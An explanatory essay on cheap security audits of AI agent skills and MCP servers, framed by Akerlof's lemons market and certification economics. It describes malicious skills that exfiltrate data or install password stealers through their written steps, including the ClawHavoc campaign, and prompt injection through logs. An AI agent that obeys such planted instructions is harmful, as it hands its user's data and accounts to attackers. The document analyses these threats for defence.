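# Cheap audits of AI agent tools and the market for lemons

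## What is being sold, and why buyers cannot judge it

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it carry out tasks for its user, such as running commands on a computer, editing files, and reading and sending email. Most agents accept add-ons, which often come from strangers. Since early 2026, a business has grown up around vouching for these add-ons. Registries show scan results beside their listings, and at least one firm sells an automated scan for a cent. The question of how much buyers learn from such cheap assurance is older than AI agents, since accountants, website-seal companies and auditors of financial software have all sold statements about products that customers could not inspect. Economists have asked since 1970 what happens to a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not.

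### Skills, servers and registries

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows with its user's permissions. The AI company Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 to give general-purpose agents expertise in particular fields, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), and opened the standard to other companies' agents that December. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, another open standard from Anthropic. One might let an agent search a customer database, for example. More than 10,000 public MCP servers were active by December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*.

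People find skills in public catalogues called skill registries. ClawHub serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own machine. The web company Vercel operates skills.sh, and SkillsMP gathers skills from the code-hosting service GitHub.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a skill for summarising a CSV file, a plain-text spreadsheet. The skill's central file, SKILL.md, opens with a name and a short description, which the agent compares with its task to decide whether to load the rest. The rest gives steps for producing a summary, in ordinary English. The last step, presented as validation, is to upload the CSV file to an outside address. The attack needs no program code, and a user could receive a good summary without ever finding out that a stranger now has the data.

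Reading the file first would catch this one, if the reader knew what to look for. Skills are short. The median length is 687 words across the 138,133 distinct skills in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), or about three minutes' reading. But suspicious features turn up in honest skills too. For example, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026), in *GitSkills*, reprint the opening of a skill that Anthropic wrote for building web pages. It has the agent run one bundled script to set up the project and another to package the result. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, searched the text of 64,324 ClawHub skills for signs of privileged access, such as shell commands or mentions of passwords, and found at least one sign in 85.06% of them. The search only matched text patterns, so that share probably overstates what the skills do. Even so, signs this common do little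 to help a buyer choose between skills.

The harm a malicious skill can do depends on the agent's permissions. It can act through accounts where the agent has already logged in, and Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, judges that installing one hands over complete control of the agent's identity. That is the worst case, and Xiong and Zhang point out that the same text can do different things on different machines, depending on what the host program allows. A malicious skill can do little harm in a sealed-off environment with no passwords, but OpenClaw, in its ordinary setup, can run commands, change files and use the network on the owner's computer.

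Using a skill does not reliably reveal what an inspection missed. The owner of a bad used car finds out when it breaks down, but a skill can do its advertised job while stealing in the background. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes how a skill can also leave behind changes that alter what the agent does the next time it runs. Destefanis and colleagues note that unclear instructions in a badly written skill may lead an agent to do a task wrongly without any error message. For many users, a skill is therefore what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality stays hidden even after use. Other users offer little help, since 77.86% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment when Xiong and Zhang counted them in June 2026.

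### How large the market is

The size of the market depends on what one counts. SkillsMP indexes over four million skill files, according to Yang and colleagues, and runs no security scanner on them. The site says a scraper regularly copies new files from GitHub, so the total measures how many files people have put online and is a poor guide to how much they are used. In July 2026, Destefanis and colleagues independently collected 3,797,117 skill files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories, and only 1,877,981 were distinct. Developers copy skills from one project to another without formal review.

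ClawHub is much smaller. Xiong and Zhang reconstructed a stock of 33,399 listings there in March 2026 and counted 65,175 in June.

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic gave the Agent Skills standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had co-founded with Block and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the format, and that people had published 1 million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times. According to Jones's *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement of the same day, the million counts only listings on skills.sh, so it does not conflict with SkillsMP's four million files. The transfer covered the name, logo, web domain and GitHub organisation, and nobody undertook to inspect skills. Anthropic proposed an initial roadmap covering versioned releases,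 a formal process for proposals, and security guidance for people who write and install skills.

### ClawHavoc

Demand for checks arose at the end of January 2026, when researchers began finding malicious skills on ClawHub, which let any GitHub account more than a week old publish freely (VPN Central, *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*). Between 27 January and 1 February they found more than 230 on ClawHub and GitHub, posing as trading bots and social media tools (ThaiCERT, *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware*, 2026). The security company Koi then published an audit of all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the time. *ClawHavoc* (Koi, 2026) counts 341 malicious skills and attributes 335 of them to a single campaign, which gave the affair its name.

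The campaign used skills with professional-looking documentation, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a YouTube summariser. A "Prerequisites" section asked the user to install a helper program. On Windows this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus software cannot inspect. On a Mac the user had to paste in a terminal command that downloaded a program to steal passwords, browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. The skill itself contained almost nothing. When VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, examined a "Yahoo Finance" skill that used the same trick, no antivirus engine flagged the file. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) concludes that "the malware is the workflow", meaning that the harm comes from the steps the user is told to follow.

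Six of Koi's 341 skills worked differently, and two of those show how little a careful installer could have done. Both provided a working search of a prediction market, but a command around line 180, inside the search function, gave the attacker access to the user's machine. The command ran only when someone used the skill as intended.

How common such skills were is less certain than the headlines suggested. Koi's first audit implies that about one in eight were malicious. By 16 February Koi had found 824 among more than 10,700, or under 8%. Unit 42 cites an estimate by the security company Bitdefender that roughly 17% of the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues of 98,380 skills from public sources, which confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 600. Yang and colleagues reviewed those 157 by hand and were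 satisfied of malicious intent in only 95. The studies looked at different collections in different weeks and defined "malicious" differently. Some of those counting also had scanners to promote, though Koi published the names of the skills it accused, which lets others check its work. For agent skills, the base rate, meaning the share of components that are bad before anyone checks them, remains uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

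Checks quickly followed the discoveries. iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal* reports that OpenClaw teamed up with VirusTotal. Koi released a skill that checks other skills against Koi's list of known bad ones. Vercel announced security partnerships for skills.sh, and its *Skills Night* credits them with making skills "something teams can rely on". Attackers also noticed the new demand, and the malicious skills that Koi found in its February update included fake security scanners.

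### Akerlof's argument

*The Market for "Lemons"*, a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof, describes the general problem using the market for used cars, where "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. The owner of a car knows how well it runs but a buyer does not, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price, which reflects the quality of the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. This lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw.

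A small example shows the steps. Suppose three developers each sell an MCP server, and a buyer cannot tell the servers apart.

| Server | Worth to the buyer | Least the seller will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $100 | $70 |
| Middling | $60 | $45 |
| Poor | $10 | $5 |

If buyers could see quality, all three servers would sell, and every sale would leave both sides better off. Since they can't, a buyer who expects an average server will pay at most $56.67. The developer of the good server needs $70 and leaves the market. The remaining two servers are worth $35 on average, which is too little for the developer of the middling server, who also leaves. Only the poor server is left, at a price of no more than $10. The market loses $45 of possible gains even though nobody has cheated.

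The result depends on the mix of quality. If eight servers in ten are good, one is middling and one is poor, the average server is worth $87 and every seller stays. In Akerlof's own version, quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and nothing sells at any price. A seller values an item at x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x. At any price p up to 2, sellers offer only items with x below p. Those items have an average quality of p/2, which is worth 0.75p to a buyer, less than the price.

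Agent skills fit this account imperfectly, most obviously because nearly all of them are free. Authors earn installations, reputation or perhaps customers for another product, and users give access to their machines. The argument about effort carries over best. Testing a skill takes time and users cannot see whether the author did it, so an author who skips it is no worse off. The market has not collapsed, however. Vercel celebrated two million installations in February 2026, and by October the total was nearly 280 million. Either users judged the average skill to be well worth the risk or, as the case of the ClawHavoc victims suggests, many of them did not take risk into account at all. In the second case, bad skills harm users without driving anybody away.

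### Careless and malicious sellers

Many flawed skills come from people like the sellers of bad products in Akerlof's model, who simply want to sell what they have. VirusTotal separates skills with sloppy security, such as passwords left in the code or needlessly broad permissions, from skills whose whole purpose is theft. It found 314 skills of the second kind under one ClawHub account. Yang and colleagues sort skills by intent and harm. They call a skill risky if it has honest aims but behaves dangerously, malicious if it is built to compromise its user, and suspicious if nobody can determine its purpose.

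Economists developed the theory of certification mostly for careless or low-quality sellers, and malicious sellers violate several of its assumptions. A careless author's mistakes stay in place until somebody finds them, and a critical report helps the author fix them. An attacker can use the same report to hide the attack better. Low prices also do not discourage attackers, whose income comes from theft. According to Koi, the Mac malware in ClawHavoc rents for $500 to $1,000 a month, which somebody was willing to pay while giving the skills away.

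Honest developers and attackers also differ in what a certificate is worth to them. In ordinary markets, a good seller can plausibly pass an inspection more cheaply than a bad one, so a certificate is some evidence of the holder's quality. But an attacker may gain more from a pass than any honest developer, and may be able to write a skill solely to pass. Any certificate that is easy to get therefore risks adverse selection, in which worse sellers are the ones who tend to take up an offer. Akerlof argued that dishonesty drives out honest business as well as costing buyers money, but he was thinking of the cheating merchant, whose harm to a customer rarely goes much beyond the price.

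### What a pass is worth

Three numbers describe how good a check is. Sensitivity is the share of truly bad components that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of sound components that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged components that are truly bad. A vendor will usually advertise sensitivity, and a developer with a blocked skill cares about precision. The person about to install something needs a different quantity, the chance that a component is bad although it passed. Write b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. Then

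P(bad | pass) = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of all components that are bad but pass the audit. The denominator is the share of all components that pass, whether bad or sound. Precision is calculated the same way from the flagged components: bs / [bs + (1 − b)f].

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 components are bad, and a scanner catches half of the bad ones but wrongly flags a tenth of the sound ones. It flags 50 bad components and 90 sound ones, so its precision is about 36%. It passes 50 bad components and 810 sound ones, so a component that passed has a 5.8% chance of being bad, compared with 10% before the check. A pass is therefore some evidence that a component is sound, but weaker evidence than most people would take a green badge to be.

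By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a component is bad by (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is 0.56 in the example. If a scanner flags bad and sound components at the same rate, this factor is 1 and a pass gives the buyer no information, however many components the scanner flags. Rubber-stamping, or issuing a pass without inspecting, is the special case where both rates are zero.

The formula is easy to misuse. It assumes that s is a fixed property of the scanner, but attackers can study a scanner and lower s for their own skills, so a test on careless skills may be a poor guide to how well it catches malicious ones. It also assumes that b describes the components actually submitted for checking, which is false if bad sellers seek out a lenient certifier. A scan also covers a skill only as it stood on one day, and a skill that sends its user to an outside web page can become harmful later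 without any change to its own text. Measured error rates for the scanners that registries now use vary widely by scanner and test set.

### From free scans to professional reports

Much of the assurance on offer is free to the user. On skills.sh, *x402* (2026) shows an audit by Gen Agent Trust Hub, dated March, that gives a skill for handling cryptocurrency payments a "Pass" and "Risk Level: SAFE". ClawHub puts several verdicts on one page. Its *Agentic X402* listing, for another payment skill, shows that all 60 security vendors consulted by VirusTotal rate the skill clean. Below that is a high-severity finding, because the skill lets an agent spend real money with a private key. Both verdicts can be right, since the vendors look for malware and the other review looks for dangerous powers, but a user in a hurry may see only the "60/60".

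Some sites also advertise their whole catalogue as audited. MarketNow offers 9,248 MCP servers and describes them all as free and security audited. Elsewhere the same page puts the number of free items at 43, which makes the audit claim harder to trust.

The next step up is payment per call. Novadyne charges $0.01 for a scan and expects the customer to be an agent. The agent requests a scan, receives the price, signs a payment in a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and repeats its request. No person needs to be involved. Novadyne's advertised tool scans a lockfile, the list of outside packages that a program depends on, so it does not assess a skill's written instructions. A package on PyPI (2026), the public index of Python software, does cover skills. Its listing offers analysis before installation, with a free tier and a charge per call beyond it.

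Reports that take professionals days or weeks cost far more than this, starting in the thousands of dollars. They include SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant gives an opinion on how a company protects its customers' data, and audits of smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The payer also differs, since the company under audit usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and shows the result to its customers.

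## When a paid auditor has reason to be honest

A buyer who cannot judge an agent skill usually cannot judge its auditor either. A report that took a week can look much like one that took ten minutes, and the seller who pays for it may be happy with either. The market for audits could therefore itself become a market for lemons. The main reason to expect otherwise is that an honest auditor may earn more over the years than a dishonest one, but only if the fee leaves enough profit to be worth protecting.

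### The reputation premium

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a firm honest when no court enforces its promises about quality. The firms in their model care only about money. Customers cannot check quality before they buy, but they share everything they learn afterwards, so a firm that passes off poor goods as good ones loses all its later sales at the higher price. If competition has driven that price down to the cost of making good products, the firm has nothing to lose and will cheat. Customers who want quality must therefore pay a premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money". For an auditor, this reputation premium is the margin above cost that it earns by being honest and would lose if buyers caught it rubber-stamping.

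Shapiro (1980) gives a formula for the premium in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*. Suppose good quality costs c to produce, the lowest quality on the market costs c₀, and r is the interest rate over one period of production. The price of good quality is then c + r(c − c₀), so the premium equals the interest on what the firm could save by cheating. If customers notice poor quality only half the time, the premium has to double.

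DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, applied similar reasoning to accountants. An audit firm that bends the rules to please one client risks losing its other clients if anyone finds out, so the future fees from those clients act as a bond. A large firm has more of these fees to lose, which makes size a rough guide to audit quality.

### A condition for honesty

In a simple illustrative model, an auditor does one job per period for a fee f (not a false positive rate). An honest inspection costs c, and rubber-stamping costs nothing. In each period that the auditor rubber-stamps, buyers find out with probability p, and the auditor then loses all future business. The discount factor d is the value today of a dollar earned next period.

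An auditor who is always honest earns f − c per period, which is worth (f − c)/(1 − d) today. One who always rubber-stamps earns the whole fee, but only for as long as nobody notices, and that income is worth f/(1 − d(1 − p)). Honesty pays when the honest income is worth at least as much, which simplifies to

c/f ≤ dp / (1 − d(1 − p))

The left side is the share of the fee spent on inspection. With d = 0.95 and p = 0.02, the right side is about 0.28, so an auditor stays honest only if inspection costs at most about 28 cents of every dollar it charges. With p = 0.2, the limit rises to about 79 cents. The lowest fee that keeps an auditor honest is therefore c(1 + r/p), where r = (1 − d)/d. This is Shapiro's formula for the case in which the worst quality costs nothing to produce.

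| Discount factor d | Chance of exposure p | Largest share of the fee that inspection can take | Lowest honest fee if inspection costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 28% | $363 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 79% | $126 |
| 0.7 | 0.02 | 4% | $2,243 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 32% | $314 |

The lower discount factor could describe a start-up that expects a roughly one-in-four chance of going out of business each period, whatever it does. Such a firm needs a much larger premium to stay honest.

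Price competition among auditors removes the premium. If rivals push the fee for a $100 inspection down to $101, honesty is less profitable than cheating even when exposure is certain, because at d = 0.95 honesty requires the inspection to cost no more than 95% of the fee. Auditors can charge a low price and stay honest only if inspection becomes much cheaper or buyers catch failures more often. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers know what quality costs and refuse to buy below the price that would keep a seller honest. A buyer who knew that a proper manual review took two days of skilled work could likewise conclude that $50 is too little to keep the auditor honest.

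The illustration makes honesty look easier to sustain than it is, partly because it ignores inspection errors. Real inspections miss things, so buyers will sometimes blame an auditor who did the work. If an honest auditor loses its business with probability q per period, the right side of the condition becomes d(p − q)/(1 − d(1 − p)). With d = 0.95, p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, inspection can cost at most 40% of the fee, about half the earlier figure. The incentive to be honest therefore depends on how much more often careless auditors lose business than honest ones. If an inspection seldom finds anything, the auditor has little reason to perform it.

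A disgraced auditor might also come back under a new name, which Klein and Leffler assume is impossible. Suppose this costs K and the auditor can charge its old fee at once. Exposure then costs it no more than K, and rubber-stamping pays whenever an inspection costs more than dpK. With K at $10,000, d at 0.95 and p at 0.02, this limit is $190, however high the fee. Shapiro assumes newcomers must sell at the lowest-quality price until they have proved themselves, which makes a fresh start expensive.

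Two further results from Klein and Leffler are quite relevant to people who sell badges. The first is that no premium is enough to keep a firm honest if everyone knows when it will close. The firm will cheat in its last period, customers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality, and the same reasoning then applies to the period before. The second is that, at an interest rate of 5%, a premium can keep a firm honest so long as cheating would not raise its output by more than twenty times. Few manufacturers could expand that much, but someone who issues certificates without inspecting anything might, if enough sellers wanted them.

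### Competition and bribes

*The Market for Liars* (McLennan and Park, 2003) models competition between reputable and disreputable auditors. Each auditor learns whether a company seeking a loan is sound, and an unsound company can offer a bribe for a clean report. If the company later fails, an investigation exposes any false report and drives the auditor out of the industry. Reputable auditors refuse bribes because they would lose high future fees. Disreputable ones accept because, in this model, refusing would never improve their reputation. Companies with good prospects pay extra for a reputable auditor. Lenders learn nothing from disreputable auditors' reports and offer the same terms to every company that has one.

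This arrangement lasts only while reputable auditors are scarce. As their market share grows, their fees eventually fall, until they too have no reason to refuse bribes. McLennan and Park conclude that the honest part of the industry needs a barrier to entry. In a doctoral dissertation on accounting, Ho (2019) finds that audit quality is highest at an intermediate level of competition, because a monopolist has little incentive to make an effort and intense competition cuts the auditor's margin.

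Bribes make honesty harder to sustain, since an auditor who takes one gains the bribe as well as the saved cost of inspection. The bribe could be a promise of more work instead of cash. In the illustration above, the expected loss from a single false report is dp(f − c)/(1 − d). For an auditor who charges $5,000 for an inspection that costs $1,000, with d = 0.95 and p = 0.02, this is $1,520. The auditor would be honest without a bribe, but any bribe above $520 would make the false report more profitable.

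Economists call this problem capture, and in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) worked out when reputation can prevent it. In each period a new seller arrives with a product worth between 0 and 1 to buyers, and only the seller knows its value. A certifier can pay to learn the value and charge a fee to announce it. It can also offer the seller the top mark for a bribe, without inspecting the product. Buyers learn the true value after using the product, and they never again trust a certifier who lied.

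Strausz finds that honesty can require a price above the one a profit-seeking monopolist would choose. At a higher price, fewer sellers buy certificates, so uncertified products are better on average and sell for more, and a bad seller gains less from a false certificate. The effect can be small. If inspection is free and bribes reach the certifier at full value, the discount factor required by Strausz's formula is about 0.857 at the monopoly price and 0.854 at the price that best supports honesty.

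Market concentration probably matters more. A certifier that serves the whole market risks all its future fees for one bribe at a time, so it can stay honest at a fee that would be too low for two certifiers sharing the same customers. The same reasoning explains why sellers need outside certifiers. With ten sellers taking turns, each would need a discount factor of about 0.96 to be truthful about its own goods, while a certifier serving all ten needs only 0.854 under the same favourable assumptions. An author who publishes one skill and moves on has even less reason to protect their reputation.

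Strausz also raises a doubt about the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the American law that separated auditing from consulting after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Lawmakers meant to make auditors harder to capture, but the separation also reduces the future income that an auditor protects by staying honest. Strausz's argument assumes that buyers always learn the truth after use, which may not hold for AI components. The victims of a malicious skill may never notice the theft, or may not connect it with whoever approved the skill.

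### Certificates that reveal very little

A single certifier can be honest and still leave buyers almost as ignorant as before. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a monopoly certifier that learns a product's quality and chooses what to publish. In the cases Lizzeri considers, the certifier profits most by publishing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard.

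An example in which inspection costs the certifier nothing shows why. Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, with every value equally likely. A certifier who publishes exact values does best by charging $25. Only sellers whose products are worth more than $50 pay, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per seller in the market. Now suppose it gives the same certificate to everyone who pays, and buyers assume that a product without one is worthless. A certified product sells for the average value of $50 and an uncertified one for nothing, so every seller will pay almost $50. The certifier earns almost four times as much, although its certificate gives buyers no information about a product's value.

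This outcome depends on buyers being suspicious of uncertified products and on sellers being unable to change quality. Bribery does not upset it, as *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out, because nobody needs to bribe a certifier whose certificates are all alike. But the result weakens when sellers choose how much effort to put into quality. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that a certifier then gives buyers better information and sellers more reason to make good products. Developers of skills and MCP servers choose how carefully to work, so this case is more relevant for careless sellers.

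Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Evans and Park (2026), in *Selling Information for Bilateral Trade*, reach a similar conclusion about firms that sell information to buyers. Competing firms would sell full information about a product's value, whereas a monopolist who can offer only one kind of report sells a pass-or-fail result. A pass-or-fail badge may therefore reflect the certifier's market power rather than a lack of effort.

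### Shopping for a good verdict

Competition can also make certificates less informative if sellers see the verdict before deciding whether to publish it. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models agencies that rate the riskiness of bonds and similar investments. An agency examines an investment, with some error, and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, and can otherwise go to another agency. An agency loses reputation if an investment it rated highly later defaults. Some investors allow for the agencies' conflict of interest, while others take ratings at face value.

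Rating agencies in this model inflate ratings when the extra fees outweigh the expected damage to their reputation. They are more likely to do this in a boom, when more investors are trusting and defaults are rarer, and for large or repeat customers. For a wide range of assumptions, the market works less efficiently with two agencies than with one. A second agency could in principle give investors more information, but the issuer can show trusting investors whichever rating is better.

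The disagreement with Lizzeri comes from different assumptions about certifiers and buyers. Lizzeri's certifiers commit to a disclosure rule and keep to it, and buyers draw the correct inference from a missing certificate. In the ratings model, agencies can slant their reports, and trusting investors do not wonder what other agencies might have found. Users who install a skill because they see a green badge are more like these trusting investors than Lizzeri's buyers.

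Sellers can shop for a favorable audit even when every auditor is honest. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) in which raters report truthfully, and noisier ratings give issuers more scope to exploit naive buyers. Suppose one product in ten is bad, and each honest auditor catches 80% of bad products and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. A pass from one auditor, chosen in advance, cuts the chance that a product is bad from 10% to about 2.4%. If sellers may try up to five auditors, whose errors are independent, and publish only a pass, two thirds of the bad products and nearly all the sound ones obtain a pass. A product with a published pass then has a 7% chance of being bad.

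Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they see a rating and that every rating become public. Payment in advance removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but without the disclosure rule, issuers could still hide bad ones. Advance payment may also weaken the agency's incentive to invest in accuracy, so Bolton and colleagues would add oversight of rating methods. ClawHub already follows part of this advice, since its listings can show an unfavourable finding beside a clean malware scan.

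### When passing is harder for bad sellers

A certificate is evidence that a seller is trustworthy only if trustworthy sellers obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives this from the same Bayesian reasoning that applies to scans. Differences in passing rates can also keep bad sellers from applying. Suppose an audit costs $100, a certificate is worth $500 to any seller, and good products pass 90% of the time while bad ones pass 10% of the time. A good seller expects to gain $350 by applying, and a bad seller expects to lose $50. Only good sellers apply, so every certified product is good even though the audit makes mistakes.

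A very low audit fee, such as one cent, does not deter bad sellers. If a bad seller can submit altered versions of its product, each with the same one-in-ten chance of passing, it will need ten attempts on average, costing ten cents in total. Nearly every product then gets certified. Even a $100 fee would not deter an attacker who values a pass at $5,000, because the attacker expects to gain $400 from a single attempt. To keep that attacker away, the test would have to pass malicious products less than one time in fifty.

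Self-selection also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. The developer of an MCP server may apply without knowing that it has a serious flaw, and the buyer is then protected only if the inspection finds it. An auditor who depends on application fees has some reason to inspect less thoroughly, because applicants who expect to fail stop paying.

Buyers should eventually ignore worthless certificates, and sellers should then stop paying for them. Edelman gives two reasons why this may take a long time. Some buyers learn slowly and judge a certificate by the companies that held it in earlier years, so a certifier that starts with good members can keep benefiting from their reputation. Other buyers never learn, and if there are enough of them, a worthless certificate stays profitable.

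### The case for cheap audits

An audit can still be both very cheap and honest, because an auditor saves almost nothing by skipping an inspection that costs almost nothing. A scan that costs a fifth of a cent to run and sells for a cent satisfies the honesty condition even if p is only 0.02. AI models are lowering the cost of inspections that used to need an expert, so this argument may come to apply to more kinds of audit.

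Automated auditors also do a lot of repeat business. If each false report has an independent 2% chance of exposing its issuer, an auditor who issues 100 false reports in a period has an 87% chance of exposure, and inspection could cost up to 94% of the fee before cheating became more profitable. Public records can also expose false reports without a victim noticing the harm. Anyone can read the text of a skill on a public registry, and if the registry keeps old verdicts, a researcher can later run a better check and see which scanners approved malicious skills.

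A company that offers free scans has no fee to lose, but it may have a reputation or other sales to protect. Klein and Leffler observe that firms spend their price premium on assets such as advertising and a well-known name, which lose their value if customers leave and so give the firms a reason to behave well. A large security company that gave away fake scans would endanger sales of its other products. There is also a case for letting sellers pay. Stahl and Strausz (2017) find that seller-paid certification can be more informative than buyer-paid certification, because buyers can also learn something from a seller's failure to produce a certificate.

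These arguments are stronger against laziness than against bribery, because a tiny fee leaves the auditor little to lose on each job. If an auditor charges a cent and handles a million jobs a period, with free inspection, d = 0.95 and p = 0.02, its expected loss from selling one false pass is $3,800. Renting the password-stealing program used in the ClawHavoc campaign for four to eight months would have cost the same amount. An auditor can also faithfully run a poor scan on every product, and a reputation for honesty will not make that scan catch more bad components.

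## Free security scans on skill registries

ClawHub and skills.sh automatically scan the skills they list, whether or not the author asks, and publish the results. Unlike in a seller-pays audit, the author cannot keep a bad result secret or choose a lenient scanner, except by moving to another registry. There is also little risk of rubber-stamping, because a scan costs so little that nobody gains by skipping it. The remaining concern is whether the scans are accurate. Five studies from 2026 suggest that a pass from one of the better scanners is decent evidence that a skill contains no familiar attack, but that most flags are false alarms.

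### Who runs the scans, and who pays

Three security companies, Gen, Snyk and Socket, scan the skills on skills.sh. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, their reports appear on each skill's page, and the installation tool displays their risk ratings before installing anything. Vercel removes skills flagged as malicious from its leaderboard and search results, and shows a warning to anyone who goes directly to the skill's page.

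ClawHub started with VirusTotal, which checks files with about seventy antivirus engines. OpenClaw has since called ordinary malware scanning "a relatively solved problem", unlike detecting skills that mislead an agent. In June 2026 it announced the addition of SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks*). ClawHub also runs its own fixed rules and AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from Tencent. In the last step, called ClawScan, an OpenAI model reads the results from VirusTotal, SkillSpector and the fixed rules, along with information about the publisher, and gives the skill an overall verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *ClawHub Security Signals*).

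Neither skill authors nor the people who install skills pay for the scans, so the cost falls on the registries and the scanning companies. On skills.sh, authors don't have to apply, because a skill joins the catalogue when somebody installs it with Vercel's tool (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026, *Context Matters*). Vercel's announcement calls the three scanning companies partners and mentions no fee. They presumably value the exposure, and Snyk advertises its role as a "primary launch partner".

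Scanning skills is cheap. Yang and colleagues estimated that a scan with a language model costs between $0.0004 and $0.55 per skill, depending on the scanner and the model. At those rates, scanning all 85,130 skills they collected from ClawHub once would cost between about $34 and $47,000.

### How a scanner reaches a verdict

ClawHub's own scanner uses only fixed rules. It searches every readable file for patterns that its developers associate with threats such as password theft, gives each match a severity, and turns the matches into a verdict. A scan takes about a twentieth of a second, but it can find only what the rules cover.

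SkillSpector first applies fixed rules, and then a language model examines each file for particular problems, such as a mismatch between what a skill claims to do and what it does. The model then reviews all the findings and drops those it cannot confirm. SkillSpector adds up the severity scores of the remaining findings, multiplies the total by a set factor if the skill includes executable scripts, and recommends against installation if the result reaches a threshold. Cisco's skill-scanner, which the registry skillmd.com uses, also combines rules with a language model, but its model can only add findings or raise their severity, so false alarms from the rules always remain.

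In AI-Infra-Guard, an AI agent does the whole scan. It opens and searches the skill's files, compares the code with the description in SKILL.md, and then rechecks its own findings. The skill starts with 100 points and loses some for each finding that remains after this recheck. AI-Infra-Guard does not give a final verdict, so Yang and colleagues counted a score of 60 or less as a block, which a single high-severity finding is enough to cause.

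A skill can pass any of these scans with findings, as long as they stay below some threshold. A skill called vercel-automation, which manages websites hosted by Vercel, received a "Pass" and "Risk Level: SAFE" from Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) on 26 April. The same report has a finding about prompt injection, the risk that an outsider plants instructions in text that the agent reads. Snyk (2026) had failed the skill four weeks earlier and rated its risk as high. Both scanners flagged that the skill reads logs that might contain planted instructions. Snyk also objected to the skill's handling of passwords and keys. The skill may have changed between the two scans, but a user who saw both reports would have had to decide which company's threshold to trust.

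### How often scanners agree

Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh: the registry's three scanners, Cisco's skill-scanner, and one they built on OpenAI's GPT-5.3. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, or 31%. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

Some of this disagreement was inevitable, because some scanners flag skills more readily than others. Socket failed 3.79% of all the skills it checked on skills.sh, while the GPT-5.3 scanner failed 27.28%. If Socket's rate was the same in the shared set, it flagged about 1,000 of the 27,111 skills, so all the scanners could have agreed on at most that many. The 33 skills they all flagged are still a small fraction of that maximum.

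ClawHub's scanners also disagree widely. Xiong and Zhang looked at 61,990 listings that had results from three scanners: VirusTotal, a set of fixed rules, and a scanner built on a language model. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 listings (38%), and only 446 were flagged by all three. Nearly all flags were for "suspicious" rather than "malicious" skills. The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious.

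Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, think scanners disagree because they look for different things. VirusTotal's engines look for known malware in a skill's files, while SkillSpector considers how much power a skill requests and whether its description discloses this. Of the 67,453 skills in the study, 468 were flagged by all three of VirusTotal, SkillSpector and the fixed rules. If each scanner had flagged its share of skills at random, all three would have flagged about 167 of the same skills, so there is some agreement, but not much.

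The final verdicts fit this explanation. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, while SkillSpector had flagged only 6.8%. Of the 25,504 skills that ClawScan judged suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%. This evidence is partly circular because ClawScan's input includes the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues warn about this and do not treat the verdicts as ground truth.

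Even if each scanner is good at its own task, users still have to decide what to do with the results. Avoiding every skill flagged by any of the three scanners would rule out 52.8% of the skills that Koc and colleagues examined. Avoiding only those with at least two flags would rule out 9.6%, but it would allow 1,821 skills flagged only by VirusTotal, the scanner that looks for known malware.

### How often scanners are right

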